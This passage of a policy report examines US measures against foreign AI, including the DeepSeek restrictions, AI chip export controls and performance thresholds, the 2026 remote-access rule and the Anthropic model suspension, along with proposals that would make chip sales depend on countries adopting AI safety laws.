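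The ban on components is narrow, though. It covers only the systems that let a car communicate or drive itself, so a car designed with Chinese engineering software is legal. It also exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified the software for its own purposes without releasing the changes. eCFR defines open source by whether people can read the complete source code, and it isn't obvious that a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, would qualify. Regulators who copied this exemption into an AI ban would have to decide whether it covered open-weight models.

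BIS can authorise an otherwise banned transaction if the seller reduces the risk enough. But China couldn't get the ban lifted by passing a better AI law, or even a better car-safety law, because the ban targets named rivals. Legislators writing a certification scheme could still reuse the ban's ownership test and declarations, and replace the two named countries with a list of uncertified ones. They would have little experience to learn from, since the first cars subject to the software ban are only now reaching buyers.

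### Restrictions on DeepSeek

US restrictions on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, mostly concern government use. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems within 30 days and barred contractors from using it on Pentagon work. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the ban also covers High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and any business in which High Flyer holds at least 20 percent. The Pentagon may extend the ban to other developers based in China if it considers them a security risk.

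Some bills in Congress would go further. One would require officials to list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and keep it out of federal agencies. ThePrint reports that a product could be removed from the list with proof that no foreign adversary controls or influences it. How well its home country regulates AI would not matter. Another bill, which Zhou describes, would stop agencies from buying American software built on a restricted Chinese model. Neither bill would affect ordinary commercial use, which the government had not restricted as of mid-November 2026.

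European and Korean regulators acted against DeepSeek mainly because of its own conduct. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company denied that European law applied to it. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February because the privacy regulator had found faults in its handling of personal data. It changed its privacy policy, and the app returned in April. The Korean case is a small example of a company changing its behaviour to regain access to a market, as advocates of a ban hope governments will do.

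Berlin's data protection commissioner came closest to judging the home country's laws. In June 2025 she reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal because the company had not shown that data sent to China would have protection equivalent to Europe's. European privacy law restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate safeguards, so a foreign government's rules on privacy and state access to data can affect what its companies may do in Europe. But none of the measures described here, in Europe, the United States or South Korea, depends on how well the home country regulates AI.

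### Whether a ban on software can work

The obvious objection to these bans is that people can get software from anywhere. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks Slashdot reposted in July 2026, that Washington could ban Chinese models from government purchasing but that banning open-source ones is "ultimately impossible". During South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek, people who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website.

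Defenders of a ban can reply that it only needs to take business away from the foreign developer. Large companies have lawyers and auditors, and few will risk a fine to save money on customer service. Apple and Google control most app downloads. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and companies that want to run a large model often rent from one of them. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, and a regulator could order those providers to stop hosting the models.

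BIS used this approach against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, in 2024. It banned new American sales and then stopped the company from updating copies already in use. Antivirus software is of little use without updates, so customers had good reason to switch even though the ban left existing copies in place. A downloaded AI model would keep working without updates, although it would fall behind newer ones.

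The reply succeeds for paid services but is weaker for models that anyone can download. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen can download a model and run it privately, so the ban gives little direct protection from the most dangerous users. It also takes little money from developers who give their models away. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. If the United States made these two American companies stop using the models, they would bear the immediate costs.

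Those developers may have more to lose later. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing wants its open-source AI to have "international influence". A ban could therefore deprive a developer of future customers and its government of influence abroad. Whether these losses would change the government's policy depends partly on the size of the closed market.

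Banning a country's AI becomes more expensive as companies come to depend on it. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimates that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months, according to IANS. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American telephone networks, years after a House committee had warned against using it. Members of a certification scheme would face similar costs whenever a country lost its certificate after years of open trade. They could give their companies time to switch, but the uncertified country would then keep its customers for longer and have less reason to regain its certificate quickly.

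## How export controls on AI chips work

Chips are easier to restrict through trade than software because they are physical objects with a measurable speed. Since October 2022, the United States has relied on both properties to build by far the largest system of controls on AI chips. Governments that wanted to enforce AI standards would probably copy much of it.

### The law, the list and the licence

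The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the US Commerce Department to list goods, software and technology and require a licence before anyone exports them, *re-exports* them (sends them from one foreign country to another), or transfers them within a foreign country. BIS, the department's export control agency, writes and applies the rules. The Act exempts BIS from the public consultation that American agencies normally hold before issuing rules, so it can publish a control and start enforcing it the same day.

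A distributor that wants to send a server full of Nvidia chips to Riyadh first looks up the server on the Commerce Control List, where AI chips are listed under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Then it checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups by the risk it sees in them. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts their number at more than 20. BIS applies the same chip rules to Macau. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that concern BIS because of national security or missile proliferation. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so the distributor needs a licence.

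When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence, it also announces how it will judge applications, so the requirement isn't necessarily a ban. Under a presumption of approval, BIS approves an application unless it finds a problem. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to overcome a strong expectation of refusal, and many exporters don't bother to apply. BIS therefore expected about 100 more applications a year when it softened its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

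The distributor must also check its customer. BIS keeps an *Entity List* of companies and institutions that can't receive some or all controlled goods without a licence, even if other buyers in the same country can. A listed company may try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to businesses at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the extension that November, during a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless officials renewed it.

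Whether exporting an AI chip requires a licence depends on the buyer's home country as well as the destination. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Under this rule, which dates from November 2023, they need a licence to supply a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Malaysia.

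BIS can also send a single company a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, saying that it needs a licence for a particular kind of sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. The letters let officials act quickly, but other companies and foreign governments can't read them to learn the rule.

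### Reaching chips made in other countries

Most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. American export law still applies to them through the *foreign direct product rule*. The rule covers a foreign-made item if its maker produced it directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and nearly every chip designer uses American design software.

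The rule can therefore cover a sale in which no American takes part. If a Chinese company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan, TSMC still needs an American licence. BIS used the rule in this way against Huawei in 2020 and wrote a version for AI chips in 2022. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how BIS extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made items in December 2024 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, most of which South Korean companies make.

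Foreign manufacturers mostly obey US export controls because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could cut them off from the American machines, parts and software their factories need. A certification scheme could use the same threat if the United States led it, but not if Brazil or India did.

A chip factory may not know what a customer's design is for. Since January 2025, BIS has told factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips for data centres. To overcome the presumption, they must show, for example, that BIS has approved the designer or that there is good evidence the chip is something else. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

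### Measuring a chip's speed

The control list has to distinguish AI chips from the processors in phones and cars, and it does so mainly by *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

An AI chip mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each result to a running total. *MacTOPS* is how many trillions of these multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. Manufacturers usually count each step as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. *Bit length* is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

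Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's legal status by quoting its speed at a different bit length. A typical AI chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so both give roughly the same TPP.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, can perform about 1,125 trillion, so its TPP is 2 × 1,125 × 16, or 36,000. The speeds in the table count each step as two operations, as manufacturers do.

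| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Position under American rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Just under a limit of 2,400 set in October 2023 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Just over the main limit of 4,800 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case review for China possible since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | About 20,900 | Just under the 21,000 limit for that review |
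| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial for China |

The strictest controls apply to data centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. They also apply to less powerful chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their *performance density* (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could divide one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and a buyer could wire them together.

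TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which matters especially when a chip runs a finished language model. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so it was good for running large models even though it was poor for training them. BIS's January 2026 policy therefore limits memory speed as well as TPP.

### Four years of changes

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that passed two thresholds, one of 4,800 for arithmetic speed and another for how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so both were legal to sell in China.

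The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later by dropping the connection test and adding a limit on performance density. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists the other changes, including the headquarters rule, a requirement to notify BIS before exporting certain chips just below the limit, and an exemption for consumer chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits, a response that any fixed limit encourages.

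In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements worldwide. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States' 18 closest partners would have been largely exempt. Exports to most other countries would have had a presumption of approval, within limits, while exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of denial.

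The middle tier had national quotas. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790,000,000, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and could double that by giving the American government certain assurances. This was an early attempt to make a country's chip supply depend on its government's promises. Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it, after protests from industry and allied governments.

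US policy on chip sales to China then changed several times in nine months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the government received 25 percent.

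BIS turned the H200 decision into a general policy on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the applicant must satisfy a list of conditions:

- American customers' orders will not be delayed, and factories will not divert capacity from chips meant for them.
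- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

Applicants must also name any remote users based in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The conditions cover American supply, military use and the security of the chips, and none concerns China's AI laws.

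Oddly, the policy let a Chinese company apply for case-by-case review of H200s bound for Shanghai, but imposed a presumption of denial if the company wanted the same chips for its data centre in Singapore. The more lenient review applied only to direct exports from the United States. BIS may have preferred these because it could test and count the chips before they left the country.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

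A company that can't import chips can rent them over the internet from someone else's data centre. BIS had long allowed this. It published an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian data centre could therefore legally rent a Chinese company access to thousands of Nvidia chips that it couldn't resell to that company.

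The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The rule regulates chips according to their intended use and still doesn't treat renting out a chip as exporting it. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

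Dividing that threshold by a chip's TPP converts it into hardware:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

The new threshold equals about 760 H100s, close to the 1,000 advanced chips at which Trager and colleagues would have required a data centre licence. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's compute limit. The 25,000 chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 were, by most accounts, A100s, which would total about 125 million TPP, ten times the new threshold. Without triggering the rule, a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to adapt an existing model or serve a moderate number of users, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

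An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if their networks let them share resources and balance work as one system. A customer could perhaps avoid the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be clumsy for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished model.

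The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later offers them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it then needs a licence. Data centres that already provided this service had 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or risk losing future supplies. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, but an operator might find it hard to confirm that a customer was using its chips only for that.

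The second part of the rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre near Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. American companies may be easier for BIS to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

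The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns foreign governments that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This would use both import and export restrictions to press governments to police their own companies. Malaysia could reduce evasion, for example by inspecting its data centres, so the warning resembles the enforcement of a standard more than the controls on China do. But that standard concerns keeping American chips away from China rather than the safety of Malaysian AI.

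BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The new rule may still change, since BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. Commenters are likely to object to the threshold and the method of adding data centres together.

### From chips to models

The Diffusion Rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* limited the control to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose weights were unpublished. BIS never enforced the control and removed it from the control list in November 2026.

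By then the government had restricted two models in another way. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access them. This included people in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, wherever it happens.

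Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company announced the shutdown the same day.

Officials had heard of a way to bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models' abilities, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence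 that anyone could use to check it.

The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and extended access to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's. It lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included actively looking for security problems and addressing them. The restriction ended because the company changed its safety practices, though it had learned the terms in private negotiations after losing its market.

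Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the letter's legal basis. The letter relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, but export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not identify the item. It also relied on rules about military intelligence users in particular countries, yet it covered every foreigner. Finally, it treated answering a user's questions over the internet as an export, although BIS had said for years in published opinions that remote use of software was not an export.

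Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. BIS would hardly need the bill if the letter's theory were right. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. The November rule on data centres avoided this question of authority by regulating the physical chips.

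The export order cut off Fable 5's foreign users within hours because the company kept the model on its own servers. A chip control takes years to have its full effect because buyers keep the chips they already own. If a certifying body found that a country's regulator had allowed the release of a dangerous model, that country's government could use a similar order to withdraw it. The order could not withdraw an open-weight model, and foreign customers who had seen an American model withdrawn so quickly might prefer to build on weights they could keep.

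### What the other chip countries control

The export controls of US allies mostly cover the machines that make chips. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences to export some of ASML's older types of lithography machine, and it later extended the requirement to more models and some measuring and inspection equipment. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, with easier procedures for sales to friendly countries. Neither government named China in its rules, though China was plainly the reason for them.

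Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic technology. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of buyers to which exports need special permission. South Korea also licenses strategic goods, but as of 2025 it had no national restriction on AI memory comparable to the American one. Samsung and SK Hynix instead had to follow the American foreign direct product rule. Relying on the American rule stops many of the sales that a national restriction would, but it leaves the decisions to the US government. If BIS relaxes a rule, as it did for the H200, a government that has relied on American law may have no restriction of its own.

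Countries already agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Its 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, keep common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each decides for itself which licences to grant. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, was stricter because any member could block another's sensitive exports to the Soviet bloc.

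The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its control lists only by consensus, so a single member can block a new control. Russia is a member, and since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has had little reason to help the others restrict technology it wants. Neither Taiwan nor China is a member. The founding document also says that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. That principle fits badly with a control designed to slow China down, though it would suit a technical standard that applied equally to every country.

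Some members have therefore acted together outside the formal process. In September 2024 BIS introduced controls on quantum computers, certain chipmaking equipment and other technologies that Wassenaar had not agreed to list. It waived many of the new licence requirements for countries that adopted equivalent controls. Japan, Britain and several others qualified early on, and more countries can qualify later without Russia's consent.

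## Making chip sales depend on a country's AI safety rules

A Saudi company that wants Nvidia's best chips needs an American licence because BIS has put Saudi Arabia in one of its groups of countries of concern. The company would still need the licence even if the Saudi government passed the strictest AI safety law in the world. BIS considers where a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips. To enforce an AI standard, BIS would also have to consider what the buyer's government requires of its AI developers.

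The rule would be easy to write. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already sorts countries into groups and announces whether it will presume approval or denial of export license applications. It could presume denial for countries that failed the standard and approval for those that met it. Convincing other governments that it would keep to both presumptions would be much harder.

### Why compliance has to bring the chips

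Suppose advanced chips are worth *V* to a country and adopting the standard would cost it *C*. Its government thinks it has a chance *a* of getting the chips if it adopts the standard, and a chance *b* if it doesn't. It gains by adopting the standard only if

(*a* − *b*) × *V* > *C*

Suppose the chips are worth $10 billion to a country and complying with the safety standard costs $2 billion. If complying raises the country's chance of getting the chips from 20 to 80 percent, the expected gain is $6 billion and the government should comply. If officials suspect that exporters would find another reason to refuse, the chance after complying might be only 30 percent, and the expected gain falls to $1 billion, which is less than the cost. The gain also falls to $1 billion if they expect exporters to sell to them anyway, with a 70 percent chance of getting the chips without complying. Exporters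 therefore lose their leverage if they turn away countries that comply or sell to countries that don't.

China's access to American chips is now about the same whether or not it adopts AI safety rules, because its AI laws play no part in American licensing. Other governments have watched American policy on chip sales to China change repeatedly. They would reasonably doubt a promise of chips in exchange for safety rules, since the next administration could withdraw it.

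### Three designs

Three proposals would attach conditions to the supply of chips. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would supply chips to countries that comply with an international AI agency's safeguards. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace would supply them to members of a club. A November 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would supply them to countries that agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

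| Proposal | Who is refused chips | Threshold | Who judges | Way back in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries outside the agency or in breach of its safeguards | "Large quantities" of the newest AI chips, with no figure | The agency monitors, and exporting countries refuse sales | Exporters reassess a country that comes into compliance |
| Chips for Peace | Nonmembers and expelled members | No figure; could include large amounts of cloud computing | A central organisation and fellow members | Accept the club's rules; no procedure for readmission |
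| Draft superintelligence treaty | Countries that haven't joined | Any AI chip; members must also declare clusters above 16 H100s | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Join and accept monitoring |

Belfield expects his agreement to grow out of the existing export controls in four phases. In the first, chipmakers and sellers record every transfer of the newest AI chips in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In the second, auditors check the records at random, and the last registered holder is responsible for any missing chip. In the third, manufacturers add security features, such as location checks or a lock that disables the chip unless it keeps receiving a signed approval. Exporters refuse large quantities of chips to countries outside the safeguards system only in the fourth phase.

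Governments have reason to complete the first three phases anyway, because each would make it harder to smuggle chips to China. Belfield considers this an advantage, since it keeps the fourth phase available for later. But governments could also complete all three and never use them to improve any country's AI laws.

He answers the objection that the agreement would antagonise China by noting that it offers China a way to regain access to chips, which the 2024 controls did not. But he also thinks the agency will probably consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because the allies fear Chinese espionage. China could then regain access this way only if the agency were willing to certify countries it wouldn't admit as members.

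The agreement is better suited to what Belfield calls "compute havens", countries that might attract AI developers with loose rules the way tax havens attract money. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that did not yet have effective frontier AI regulation. He warns that they would resent the condition, but unlike China, they could probably meet it and get the chips.

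Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would regulate dangerous frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to keep high-risk systems away from nonmembers. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the burden of regulation, while export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting the members. The safety rules would be narrow, leaving each country free to regulate a model as it liked if tests showed that the model didn't add meaningfully to large-scale risks.

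O'Keefe also suggests that members adopt procedures to keep their more powerful partners from acting alone. That could make the promise of chips more believable, because the United States would find it harder to cut off a compliant member over an unrelated dispute.

The clearest promise is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the institute's draft treaty, which gives AI chip sales to members a presumption of approval and sales to nonmembers a presumption of denial. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter because a country could join, equip its factories and then leave. Even members could buy these machines only if the United States and China both agreed. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

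To get chips, members would have to accept strict limits on AI development. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only have required a licence, and would restrict research into better training methods. Its drafters accept that governments don't yet have the political will for this. Because the treaty also allows members to use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against dangerous projects, it would be hard to tell how much the offer of chips had contributed to a country's compliance.

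### A bill that requires "comparable" laws

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would make chip exports depend on the laws of the buyer's country. The bill is mainly about American data centres, and would stop companies from building or upgrading them until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. But its fourth section would order the Commerce Secretary to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without "comparable" laws.

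The bill defines the hardware as semiconductors, integrated circuits and any product containing them, with no minimum speed. Officials would have to judge each export by its intended use, which must be in an AI data centre or in training or deploying AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define.

The bill would compare foreign laws with American laws that don't exist yet, so a foreign government would struggle to find out what it had to do. The bill describes what the American laws must achieve and leaves Congress to write them later, but the export ban would start on the day the bill became law. Under a strict reading, hardly any country would qualify, because the first requirement is that the government review and approve AI products before release. Even the EU's AI Act doesn't require that for general-purpose models, so the United States would be refusing chips to countries such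 as France while having no such law itself.

It is also unclear how much of the list a country would have to match. The benchmark laws must prevent AI from displacing workers, share AI companies' wealth "with the people of the United States", let local communities reject data centres, and ensure that new data centres create union jobs. A country with excellent safety rules but weak unions might or might not qualify. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), says the ban covers countries that lack "equivalent safety and environmental laws". This omits the labour provisions, and "equivalent" sounds stricter than "comparable". But the export clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same wording as the Senate's.

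The foreign laws must be "in effect", but the bill doesn't mention enforcement, so a country might qualify with a law that no regulator enforced. The bill also doesn't give countries a way to apply for recognition, a deadline for the decision, an appeal, or a warning before they lose their status. A Commerce Secretary could accept or reject almost any AI law as comparable, depending on whether they wanted to sell chips, so foreign governments would have trouble predicting how the next Secretary would treat their laws.

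Legislators could fix most of these problems by limiting the comparison to safety rules, referring to a published international standard, and having an outside body assess countries by a fixed date. The clause would then be much like the export half of the certification scheme.

The bill has little chance of passing in its present form. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. At the end of August, the legislative tracker LegiScan (*US SB4214*, 2026) listed no action on the Senate version since its referral to committee in March. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, and it went to two committees. Both versions will expire if they haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

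Another bill, unveiled by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It is much more general about exports. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists export controls among the policies the United States would use to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The summary doesn't specify which countries would face controls or how they could get them lifted.

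Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would also have to pursue international agreements. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry and elsewhere had objected to a compulsory American pause without such agreements. Making chip sales depend on a country's AI safety rules would partly address that objection, because it would slow foreign developers whose governments refused to pause.

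Governments might find such a ban hard to copy, however. It would cover systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits. If so, a government that had to match the ban to get chips would first have to take existing products off its market. The bill is also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

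### What the Diffusion Rule tested

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration soon dropped, offered more chips in return for commitments from governments and companies. A middle-tier country could have doubled its quota by giving assurances, mainly about export controls and the security of technology. A company could apply to become a "validated end user" and buy far more chips if its data centres met conditions on cybersecurity, physical security, staff vetting and reporting.

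A certification scheme could reuse parts of this design. Quotas would let exporters reward partial compliance, so a government whose laws met most of a standard would receive some chips and have a reason to meet the rest. A threat to reduce sales is also more believable than a threat to end them, because exporters would lose less business. The design's conditions on data centres also let officials keep checking on buyers after delivery.

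But BIS wrote the security conditions to prevent the theft and diversion of chips and model weights. A company could meet them while training a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities, in a country with no AI law. The tiers did not follow national AI regulation either. Germany was among the 18 closest partners and Poland was in the middle tier, though the EU AI Act applies in both.

### How far chips resemble uranium

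Belfield borrows from nuclear law because he sees training a frontier model as similar to enriching uranium. Both need an input that is expensive and hard to make, and both take place in large facilities that outsiders can detect. A government that controls the input can stop a dangerous project before it succeeds. It can also leave most other trade alone. Belfield and his colleagues estimate that the newest AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

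The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for conditional supply, but a narrower one than Belfield's account suggests. It forbids members to send nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards apply to that material. The treaty does not make supply depend on the buyer's other activities. The main exporters, who coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed only in 1992 to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. In 2008, under US pressure, they exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty.

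Chip exporters could likewise monitor each exported chip, as in the first three phases of Belfield's proposal, or judge the whole country, as in the fourth. If they judged countries, they would probably face the same pressure to make exceptions for useful allies.

The nuclear analogy is weakest when it comes to telling harmless uses from dangerous ones. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment level, which is below 5 percent in fuel for most power reactors and usually about 90 percent in weapons. No measurement of a chip makes that distinction, because the same thousand H100s can forecast the weather one week and train an AI model to write malicious software the next.

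Chips also go out of date, whereas enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely. Belfield thinks this gives exporters leverage, since a country can't stockpile chips and stay competitive. He is right about commercial pressure, but the argument is weaker if exporters want to stop a country from building something dangerous, because better algorithms keep making old chips more useful. Even if algorithms improve only threefold a year, the slowest estimate mentioned earlier, a country cut off today could do 27 times as much with the same chips after three years. Its companies might be far behind the leaders by then and still be able to build a model that would be dangerous now.

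The locks in Belfield's third phase could make a cut-off work faster by letting exporters disable chips they had already sold. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that locks able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. But buyers would have good reason to avoid chips that a foreign government could switch off.

The two markets also differ in who buys and sells. Governments dominated the nuclear trade from the start, and the American government owned all the enriched uranium in the United States until 1964. AI chips are sold by private companies, mostly to other private companies. The sellers lose revenue whenever a government refuses a licence, and they have the money to lobby against the policy, as they did against the Diffusion Rule. Among the buyers, cloud companies and AI developers are the first to lose out, and they then have to persuade their own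 government to change its laws.

### Rival suppliers and shared benefits

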